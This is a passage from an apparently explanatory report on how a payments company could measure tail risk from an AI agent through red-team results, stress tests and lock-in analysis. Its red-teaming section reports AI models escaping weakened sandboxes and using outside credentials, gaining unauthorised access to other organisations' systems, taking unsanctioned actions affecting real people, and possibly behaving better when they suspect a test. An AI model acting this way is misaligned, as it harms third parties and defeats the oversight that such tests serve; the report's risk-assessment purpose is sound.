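Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack produced a violation for between 20% and 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models. This roughly matches the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the results apply to a well-informed attacker rather than a typical one.

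Attacks also carried over between models, especially those from the same developer. If the payments company kept a second model from its provider as a backup, an attack that worked on the main model might well work on the backup too. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The models in the competition are now old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Defences have improved in at least one respect. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Time is a useful measure because the company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. Several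 hours of expert work may deter a casual attacker but won't deter a gang that hopes to redirect a day's payments.

### When the setting or the model changes

A failure rate measured in a test applies to that test's conditions, and small changes in those conditions can change the rate a lot. Anthropic's tests of sandbox escape are an example. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives its Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models run without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products.

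A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, so a risk register entry that gave only a percentage would be nearly useless without the definition. The newest models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A third measure, between these two, counts any use of outside credentials or files. In tests with a weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

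The instructions also mattered. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the testers told models what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. With two further safeguards, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each zero comes from about 1,700 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still roughly 1 in 570, by the rule of three. That bound would apply only to scenarios like these, and Anthropic cautions that the results are not probabilities for real use.

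The payments company therefore needs to run its own tests on a copy of its network, using the agent's real instructions and permissions. It can also have the agent propose changes in response to live traffic while engineers keep making the actual changes. The proposals would be a representative sample of what the agent does in ordinary work, but the company wouldn't see the effects of any that weren't applied.

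The model also changes. In Anthropic's test, the rate of unjustified use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6% or less for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic thinks that training on respect for boundaries helped but hasn't fully explained the fall. A customer can't count on every update being an improvement, particularly if the developer isn't sure which part of the training made the difference. When the provider updates its model, the payments company has to rerun its 3,000 trials, because the clean results came from a model it no longer uses. Repeating the same trials lets the company compare versions, but it should also add new ones each time, since a model or its safeguards may have been tuned to pass the old set.

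Records of real incidents are a check on red-team results because they come from conditions that no tester designed, but searches of those records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

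Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but that rate means very little because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. All four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. It would be more useful to count only the runs with a similar opportunity, and there were certainly far fewer of those. The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low in its system card for Mythos 5.1, which cited the greater uncertainty they had created.

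### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's own investigations, Mythos 5.2 shows more awareness of being tested than the company's other recent models.

This makes the 3.1% hard to interpret. A model might never use outside credentials or files when it suspects a test, but use them in 39% of other runs, which was Mythos 5's overall rate. If it suspected a test in 92% of runs (an illustrative figure), its measured rate would be 8% of 39%, or about 3.1%. So a model can score very low without behaving any better when it believes the situation is real.

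That extreme case is probably wrong for Mythos 5.2. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act the same way. As cheema describes it, Anthropic's measure counts a transcript only if readings of the model's internal states connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Even if such awareness always prevented unjustified use of outside resources, the rise from 35% to 43% would have reduced Mythos 5.1's rate of 12.7% only to about 11%, still far above the 1.6% or less that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2. Unless the sandbox test is much easier to recognise than the audits, something else, most likely better training, must explain most of the fall.

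These sums combine figures from different tests, so they aren't conclusive. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid on a real system. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation.

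Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test of Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions, some of which affected real people, in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

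Testers could learn more by giving a model several versions of the same task, ranging from obviously artificial to as realistic as possible. If the failure rate rises with realism, the rates from the less realistic versions are too optimistic. The payments company is better placed to run these tests than its provider because it has years of recorded traffic and the agent's real tools. Having the agent make proposals on live traffic is better still, because there is then little to show the agent that it is being tested.

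### Recording a finding so that the register can use it

"The red team got the agent to change settings for every bank" is alarming, but nobody could turn it into a likelihood or check later whether a repair had worked. A usable finding might look like this, with illustrative details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The provider's March model, with the agent's live instructions, on a copy of the payment system. Automatic limit on; no engineer approving changes. Testers could alter one bank's messages and nothing else. |
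| Attempts | 600 attempts, 12 of which changed a setting for all 40 banks. The first success was attempt 85. |
| Attacker effort | Two experienced testers for nine days. They had read the agent's instructions. An attacker would need the access of an ordinary employee at one bank. |
| Severity | In the copy, resent payments overloaded the system within 20 minutes. Estimated loss on a payday: £80 million. |
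| Fix | The agent can no longer change more than five banks' settings on the strength of one bank's messages. |
| Retest | The original 600 attempts: no successes. Another 400 attempts by testers who knew about the fix: two successes, each affecting one bank. |

The test conditions show which safeguards the testers faced. No engineer was approving changes, so the 12 successes are evidence about what the agent proposes and whether the automatic limit stops it, but not about how well engineers review changes. The number of attempts matters because 12 successes in 600 attempts and 12 in 12 would need very different responses. Attacker effort helps the company judge who could repeat the attack. The company should record what the testers knew as well as how long they took, since an outsider without the agent's instructions might need months.

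The testers saw an overload in a copy of the system. The register's severity figure of £80 million is the company's estimate of what a similar overload would cost on a real payday, and it could be wrong even if the attack works every time.

The retest with new attacks is the more informative of the two, because a repair can block the original 600 messages and still leave the agent open to a slightly different one. By the rule of three, no successes in 600 attempts gives an upper bound of 1 in 200 on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn from the same pool, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that pool. Two of the new attempts succeeded, so the agent can still make a harmful change and the company doesn't have grounds to close the entry. It does have grounds to lower the severity of this route, because each success reached only one bank.

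A search that finds nothing needs the same record, including the conditions, the number of attempts and the effort. The model version is especially easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct later. If the company records it, it can see as soon as it updates the model which results came from the old version and which tests it has to repeat.

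## What does a stress test show that a red team does not?

In the red team's record for the payments agent, a copy of the payment system overloaded within 20 minutes. A stress test begins at about that point. Red teams look for a way to make a system fail, and their job is largely done once they find one. Stress testers assume that the failure, or some other severe shock, has already happened, and measure how the system and its operators cope. They don't need to know how the shock got past the safeguards.

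Stress test results are therefore useful even against failures the red team missed. Whatever put a wrong setting into 40 banks, the company's engineers still have to notice it, stop the agent and restore the old setting. Brown compares stress tests to fire drills, which also prepare people for a bomb threat or a toxic spill.

### Scenarios and pass marks in banking

Banks and their supervisors have used stress tests for decades. According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing*, the aim is a financial system "strong enough to withstand severe scenarios such as a financial crisis".

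Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, and £100 billion of loans and other assets, with the riskier ones weighted more heavily. Its capital ratio is 10%. Supervisors write a scenario in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third, and estimate that the bank would lose £5 billion. That would cut the ratio to about 5%. If the pass mark is 6%, the bank fails the test and has to raise capital or take less risk.

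Supervisors usually want a scenario that is severe but plausible. Brown explains that an extreme scenario brings out effects that never appear on ordinary days, while a plausible one lets people work out what choices they would have. Banks often began with a loss three to ten times their value at risk and compared it with past crashes, such as those of 1929, 1987 and 2008. It isn't clear what multiplying by ten would mean for a technology shock.

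The payments company can get round this for some scenarios. For example, it can multiply the number of payments it handled on its busiest payday. The loss of its AI model can't be scaled this way because the model is either available or not, so the severity of that scenario depends on how much notice the provider gives and how long the model is unavailable.

Operational stress tests, unlike financial ones, usually have a time limit as the pass mark. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has an "impact tolerance" for payments, meaning the most disruption it will accept. It originally expected critical payments to go out by the end of the day they were due. The payments company might require its engineers to notice a harmful setting within 30 minutes, stop the agent within another 10, and send every payment due that day before midnight. These limits, like all the company's figures,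 are illustrative. The company should write its limits down before the test, because after a three-hour outage, people who want to launch will be tempted to decide that three hours is acceptable.

### Starting from ruin

In an ordinary stress test, the testers start with a shock and work out the damage it would do, but in a reverse stress test they start from ruin, such as the company's bankruptcy, and work out what could have led to it.

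Brown describes one way to run a stress test. A group of people from different departments picks a disaster, preferably an implausibly large one, and discusses the most plausible path to it. Brown would begin with junior employees, who often know things that senior ones don't. After several such discussions of different disasters, the group starts to notice bottlenecks, which are events that many of the paths share. Technical experts can then judge how likely and how serious those events are.

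At the payments company, the disaster might be a week in which no payments move at any of the 40 banks. One group of employees traces it to a bad model update, another to a dishonest colleague and another to a flooded data centre. In all three discussions, a junior engineer mentions that the restore tool logs in with the same account as the agent, so locking out the agent also locks out the tool. The red team had no reason to look for this fault, because it has no effect until somebody tries to recover.

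The largest recent exercise of this kind covered 110 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points (*ECB to assess banks’ stress testing capabilities to capture geopolitical risk*, 2026). The banks could generally produce meaningful scenarios from their own weaknesses, though their methods need some refinement (ABBL, *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus*, 2026).

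A loss of 3 points would leave most banks far from failure. A bank that began at 16%, for example, would still have 13%. Each bank also wrote its own scenario, according to Starling Insights' *ECB Prioritizes Geopolitical and Operational Resilience* (2026), so it could choose one it already knew how to manage.

### Five tests for the payments company

The company can run most of its tests on a copy of the payment system with recorded payday traffic. Its engineers should know that tests will happen, but not when.

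| Assumed condition | What the company measures | Number for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws the model without notice | Share of the agent's work that engineers can do by hand | Urgent changes missed per day without the agent |
| Load rises tenfold | Time spent on each approval, and harmful settings approved | Chance that an engineer approves a harmful setting under pressure |
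| A data feed that all the monitoring shares is wrong | Time until somebody notices | Detection time when the alarms share the fault |
| A faulty update reaches all 40 banks | Time to detect, halt and restore | Length and cost of an outage |
| Key engineers are absent | The same times, with other staff | Upper end of the cost |

**The provider withdraws the model.** This is the easiest test to run, because the company can switch the agent off on a quiet day. It is also realistic, since Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. The agent makes 100,000 changes a year, or about 274 a day. If the engineers can make 60 a day by hand, they cover 22% of them. On an ordinary day only 50 changes are urgent, so the engineers can make those and let the rest wait. On a payday 90 are urgent, and they miss 30. From the number of urgent changes missed, the company can estimate what losing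 the model would cost, which it could not do from the 22% alone.

**Load rises tenfold.** An engineer has to approve any change that affects more than five banks. Suppose 14 such changes arrive on a normal day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, which adds up to a little over two hours. At ten times the load, reading them all properly would take over 23 hours, so the engineer on duty has to let the queue grow or read less carefully.

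The testers can find out which by mixing 20 known harmful settings in with the genuine proposals. Suppose engineers approve four of the 20 on a normal day, which matches the 1-in-5 chance in the company's register, but approve 12 under the tenfold load. If harmful settings mostly arrive on such days, the register's estimate of a payday failure rises from 1 in 200 a year to 3 in 200. They may well do so, because heavy traffic makes banks' computers reply slowly, and slow replies mislead the agent. Because 20 settings is a small sample, the true share that engineers approve under pressure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

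**A shared data feed is wrong.** After the red team's attacks, the company stopped the agent from changing more than five banks' settings in response to one bank's messages. That limit doesn't help if the fault is in a feed that reports on all 40 banks. Suppose the agent, the engineers' screens and the automatic alarms all use the same feed of banks' reply times. When testers corrupt the feed, every screen looks normal, and the engineers learn of the problem 95 minutes later from a simulated complaint from a bank.

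The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a similar test from 2022, in which providers and users of a British retail payments scheme modelled a disruption that corrupted data. The test showed that firms need ways to reduce the harm, such as giving customers credit, as well as another route for the payments. The Financial Policy Committee also revised its tolerance for payments after the test. Restarting quickly can be the wrong response when data is corrupted, because it may send thousands of people the wrong amount. The payments company should therefore measure how long it takes to work out which records are correct, and how soon the banks could offer an overdraft to someone whose wages haven't arrived.

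**A faulty update reaches every client.** Here the testers put the payday setting into all 40 banks on the copy and start a clock. They then repeat the exercise for the last of the five tests, **with key engineers absent**, by telling the two people who know the restore tool best to stay at home and not answer their phones. The results might be:

| | Full team | Two key engineers absent |
|---|---|---|
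| Notice the problem | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Stop the agent | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Restore the old settings | 50 minutes | 4 hours |
| Clear the delayed payments | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Outage, after the 20 minutes before overload | 2 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| Cost at £10 million an hour | £27 million | £80 million |

*All figures are illustrative.*

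The register's estimate for the outage was eight hours, or possibly half an hour with the restore tool. Even the full team took much longer than half an hour, partly because nobody had allowed for the delayed payments. Eight hours now seems a fair estimate for a day when two particular people are away.

Assuming a constant cost of £10 million an hour is probably too simple. The cost may jump if an outage lasts past the time banks close their books for the day, because wages then arrive a day late. Banks could also lengthen the outage, since a bank that sees payments going wrong may disconnect from the company to protect itself and then need persuading to reconnect. In its 2024 test of wholesale services, the Bank of England found that firms need to understand disconnection better, so that they cut only the dangerous links. The payments company should ask a few of its banks to take part in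 its own stress test.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put Waymo's driverless taxis through something close to the tenfold-load test. A fire at an electricity substation cut off about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for staff to confirm what to do. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars waiting at junctions added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

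A red team that tested one car at one dark traffic light would probably have been satisfied, because the car stops, requests confirmation and drives on. The trouble arose because too many cars requested confirmation at the same time. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it operated at a smaller scale, and its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively on their own. The payments company's rule that an engineer must approve large changes is a similar precaution, and it works only as long as the engineers can keep up with the requests.

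The power cut happened on a Saturday, so it didn't test how the cars would have coped during a weekday rush hour. It also didn't test how they would cope with an earthquake that took down the mobile network as well as the power.

### Why the probability has to come from elsewhere

A stress test measures the consequences of a condition that the testers impose, so they can't learn from it how often the condition will occur. The payments company could run its faulty-update test every week for a year and still not know whether to expect such an update once in ten years or once in a thousand.

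The company has to find those probabilities elsewhere. Its staff rota might show that both key engineers are away on one payday in 12. The average cost of a payday failure is then 11/12 of £27 million plus 1/12 of £80 million, or about £31 million. This calculation assumes that absences and failures are unrelated, but the last payday before Christmas tends to have both heavy traffic and many staff on holiday. The company's estimate for the withdrawal of the model will be much rougher, because it has only its contract and a short history of providers' behaviour to work from.

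The tenfold-load test did produce a probability, 12 in 20, but that too is conditional, because it describes what engineers do once the load has risen. It can replace the 1-in-5 in the register only for days with tenfold load, and somebody still has to estimate how many of those days there will be.

### What financial authorities are testing in 2026

The Bank of England will include frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 test of operational resilience. It confirmed the plan in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the financial sector respond to disruption involving AI and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of the firms that replied expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have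 a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

Firms take part in the Bank's operational tests voluntarily and in rotation. The 2026 test, which is still running, assumes that a cloud provider and other suppliers have failed. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. An industry group simulated a similar failure in October 2026. The authorities have scheduled an exercise for December to test how they would coordinate with one another if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

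The payments company may learn more from the cloud exercises than from the AI one. The 2027 scenario seems to be mostly about attackers who use AI against financial firms, but the payday failure involves no attack. A cloud outage has much the same effect as an AI provider withdrawing its model. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the factors that increase operational risk.

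The G7's plans are less advanced. Its finance ministers discussed simulated AI attacks on their countries' largest banks when they met in Bangkok in October 2026. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that they had agreed to hold exercises (Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), relaying the Financial Times), but the ministers were still working out the details.

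The Bank of England is also considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide scenario, but had decided nothing by late October (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)). These scenarios cover markets and investors as well as banks. One worry is that AI trading agents would all respond similarly to a shock and make it worse. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system* reports that the Bank told MPs it was working with other central banks on tests of this herding. It is hard for a single firm to test how a shock would spread between firms in this way. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the international Financial Stability Board, has asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier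 AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half had run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG is a consultancy and stands to gain if banks feel unprepared, but the executives' confidence clearly isn't based on much testing.

### The Irish banks that passed

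A bank can also pass a stress test and need rescuing soon afterwards. In July 2010, the European Union's committee of banking supervisors published the results of tests on 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue package, including up to €35 billion for its banks.

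The supervisors had left out much of what went wrong. They counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the larger amounts that banks meant to keep, and they assumed that no European government would default. They also tested only capital, and a capital ratio doesn't measure whether depositors will withdraw their money. Irish banks were losing deposits that autumn and came to depend on loans from central banks.

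The authorities published the results to reassure investors about the banks, but a pass meant only that a bank would survive one particular scenario. That scenario didn't happen, so the reassurance was of little use to them.

One response is to make the scenarios harsher. In March 2011, the Central Bank of Ireland published a tougher test, having hired an outside firm, BlackRock, to estimate the losses on loans. Under this test, four banks needed €24 billion of new capital, including €18.5 billion for the two that had passed the previous summer. The new test was harsher and more independent, and conditions had worsened in the meantime, so we can't say how much each of these contributed to the result.

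A stress test needs to measure the right risk as well as be severe enough. In the European test of July 2011, the Belgian-French bank Dexia kept a capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. It needed a government rescue that October because it could no longer borrow the short-term money it relied on. A deeper recession in the scenario would have reduced the 10.4%, but the test would still have measured Dexia's capital rather than its ability to keep borrowing.

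Reverse tests handle this problem better. A group that started from "the bank can't pay its depositors tomorrow" would have quickly identified short-term borrowing as a possible cause. But the group can only find paths to failure that someone in the room can imagine, and most people draw on what has already happened. Supervisors' models have a similar limitation, which Buch (2025), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, calls the "risk assessment paradox" in *Evidence-based supervision*. Many of the tools depend on past data, so they may become less useful just when supervisors most need to look ahead. Buch still thinks the analysis is worth doing.

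People also tend to write tests they expect to pass, and independent design guards against this. The head of payment operations at the payments company wants the agent in service, and so shouldn't choose the shock, the date or the pass mark. The 40 banks would be better placed to choose them, since they and their customers would bear most of the £80 million. But the banks know much less about how the system works, so they should first talk to the junior engineers who knew about the shared login.

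## What does a lock-in analysis examine?

When the payments company switched off its agent for a stress test, the engineers knew they could switch it back on the next day. A lock-in analysis examines what would happen if they couldn't, or if they had to keep running an agent they no longer trusted. Lock-in means that stopping, replacing or reversing a deployment has become very costly or impossible. It usually develops slowly, so the analysis has to consider the company's situation two years after launch as well as on launch day.

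Lock-in matters to tail risk because losses grow the longer a harm lasts. A failure that costs £10 million an hour (an illustrative figure, like all the company's numbers) costs at most £10 million if engineers stop it within an hour. If nothing can replace the failing system, people may have to endure the harm for months because switching it off would hurt them even more.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recourse, which halts a harm, from repair, which corrects it. In the stress test, the payments company's full team did both within an hour. But neither step gives the company another way to do the agent's work. If the fault lies in the model itself, the engineers can stop the agent quickly but still have nothing to replace it with.

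### The questions to ask

Lock-in analysis has no standard form. Economists study switching costs, financial regulators ask for exit plans, and some AI researchers worry about lock-in across whole societies. For a single deployment, the analysis needs to cover at least the subjects below.

| Subject | Question | The payments company's answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ties | What would engineers have to rebuild for another model? | The agent's instructions and its connections to 40 banks' settings |
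| Data and contracts | Can the company take its records with it, and how much notice would it get? | It owns its logs. The provider can withdraw the model without notice. |
| Human skill | Who could still do the work by hand? | Twelve engineers now, perhaps five in two years |
| Dependence of others | Who relies on the service, and what else could they use? | 40 banks, six of which have another route for payments |
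| Legal and political barriers | Who could forbid the company to stop, or force it to? | Its contracts with the banks forbid a sudden halt. A government could order one. |

Technical ties are easy to underestimate because software that connects to one model can usually connect to another within days. Getting the same behaviour from the new model is harder. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to "transplant". The payments company's engineers may have spent months rewording the agent's instructions until the model stopped treating slow replies as lost messages, and another model might respond differently to the same instructions.

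A lock-in analysis examines whether legal or political barriers could stop a company from shutting down an AI system. A bank regulator might not let the company suspend a service that millions of people need on payday, even if the company has lost confidence in the AI agent running it. Political pressure can have the same effect even where no law applies, since the people who depend on a system will object to losing it.

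### The exit calculation

Suppose the provider withdraws the model without notice. The banks will tolerate one day of disruption, but the company estimates that replacing the model would take 120 days: 20 to choose another provider and sign a contract, 40 to rebuild the connections and rewrite the instructions, and 60 to repeat the trials and satisfy the banks. In the stress test, engineers could make 60 of the agent's 274 daily changes by hand. By cancelling leave and borrowing staff, they could raise this to 82, or 30%, but only for five days, because everyone involved has other work that can't wait longer than that.

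Days without cover = replacement time − notice − days of manual work − days of disruption tolerated

= 120 − 0 − 5 − 1 = 114

This assumes, in the company's favor, that 30% of the volume is enough. That may be true on an ordinary day, when only 50 changes are urgent. But 90 are urgent on a payday, and some of the changes that engineers postponed on Monday will be urgent by Friday. If the banks count any shortfall as disruption, they will tolerate only one day of it, and the gap is 119 days.

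The gap also means that the company would tolerate faults it would never have accepted at launch, as long as the agent could still run. Suppose each day without cover costs the banks and their customers £1 million. Switching the agent off would then cost £114 million, compared with £80 million for a payday failure. The company would do less damage by keeping an agent that was certain to cause one payday failure during those four months. In practice it could narrow the agent's permissions instead of switching it off completely, so the analysis should list which of the agent's tasks the company could take away first.

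Several measures would shrink the gap:

| Measure | Effect | Days without cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replacement takes the full 120 days | 114 |
| A standby contract, with connections built in advance | Only the 60 days of trials and approvals remain | 54 |
| 90 days' notice in the contract | Replacement starts 90 days before the model goes | 24 |
| A second provider's model, already tested and approved | The company switches within a day | 0 |
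| Cautious fixed settings that need only 40 changes a day, and a permanent team to make them | Manual work continues until the replacement is ready | 0, but payments are slower |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Longer notice takes only some negotiation to get, but it fails if the provider breaks the contract, goes bankrupt or has to obey a government order. The second model and the fixed settings would each reduce the gap to zero, and the company has reason to want both. A second model would let it carry on almost as before, but the two models might share a weakness or run in the same data centre, whereas the fixed settings need no model. Either measure can go out of date. If the company approved the second model in March and has rewritten the agent's instructions since, it may find in November that it needs another 60 days of trials.

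### Exit plans under EU law

Part of this analysis is compulsory for most of the EU's financial sector. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, payment institutions, insurers and many other financial firms. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the provider without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service that clients receive. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and its data to another provider or back in-house. The plan must be documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed.

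Article 29 also requires a firm to consider, before signing a contract, whether the provider would be hard to replace. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves.

If some of the 40 banks are in the EU, they need an exit plan for the payments company. They also have reason to ask whether the company has one for its AI provider, because a bank that needs a year to replace the company is indirectly locked in to the model as well. The transition period helps only if the provider is free to continue the service.

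### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore had to disable both models "abruptly" for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

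About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that customers everywhere had Fable 5 back by 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days, 13 more than the payments company could have covered with five days of manual work and one day of patience.

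Many users could easily switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Cosmic, a software company whose customers run AI agents, offered this option and told customers in its notice *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any agents rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back. A company whose agents were rerouted should check which model they are using now, because its test results may come from the other one.

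Marchandon reported in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that large European companies reacted by speeding up plans to spread their work across several providers. In Birchall's *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (2026), Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the US could cut off access, and added that there was no ready alternative. Birchall also cites a survey in which 43% of UK organisations still put cost and performance ahead of keeping AI under national control.

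The withdrawal seems to have done little damage, but this is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Forrester, a research firm, argues in *Total Recall* that the models were so new that most companies hadn't yet built them into their products. This is the analysts' reasoning, not a measurement, but later spending data fit it. Wright (2026), in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, reports figures from Ramp, a payments firm that tracks spending at 70,000 businesses. Even in August, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8. The order had removed a model that few businesses relied on and left the one most were paying for. It showed how little notice a customer may get, but we can't tell from it how losing a model would affect a company that had used it daily for two years.

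Forrester recommends software that can send work to different providers, fallback models the company has tested in advance, and an inventory of every process that depends on a particular model. The inventory has to include models inside products bought from other suppliers. A bank that has no contract with Anthropic might still lose a service because its payments company relies on Anthropic's models.

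Forrester also thinks that replacing an American provider with a European or Chinese one only moves the risk to another government. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council instead called for more European digital autonomy. For the payments company, a provider's nationality probably matters less than having two providers that no single order could stop on the same day.

### Loss of skill

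The exit calculation is based on engineers being able to make 82 changes a day. Two years after launch, they may be able to make fewer, because people lose skills they don't use.

The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. Doctors at these centres still did some colonoscopies without AI. The study compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

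Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners who had never learned to work without help can't explain the result.

The study was observational, however, and patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier and later periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those that used the AI, and hurried doctors miss more. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the original rate. Either the doctors had become worse at searching by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had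 changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow over the years or how quickly practice would reverse it.

*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines AI lock-in as people relying on AI so heavily that they lose skills and can no longer function independently. They are then vulnerable whenever the AI becomes unavailable or someone tampers with it. Kim and colleagues trace the problem from individuals up to national infrastructure, and warn that service failures or international conflict could make it far worse. They reason from detailed scenarios, which give stronger support for preparing than for the title's claim that lock-in is in progress.

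An organisation can also lose skills through staff turnover, even if no current employee forgets them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which a company that automates routine work stops producing the people who could later check the machines, because experts learn by doing that work early in their careers. At the payments company, the engineers who remember working by hand will retire or leave, and their successors will only ever have approved the agent's proposals.

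If manual capacity falls by 20% a year, the 82 changes a day will drop to about 52 after two years. That barely covers the urgent work on an ordinary day and little more than half of it on a payday. To prevent this, the company could reserve 5% of changes, about 14 a day, for engineers to make by hand. It should choose them at random so that engineers don't get only the easy ones. The company could also measure how long the engineers take and how many mistakes they make, to check whether the exit plan is still realistic.

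### A locked-in customer and its provider

Lock-in may also make the provider less careful. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game between an AI provider and its customer.

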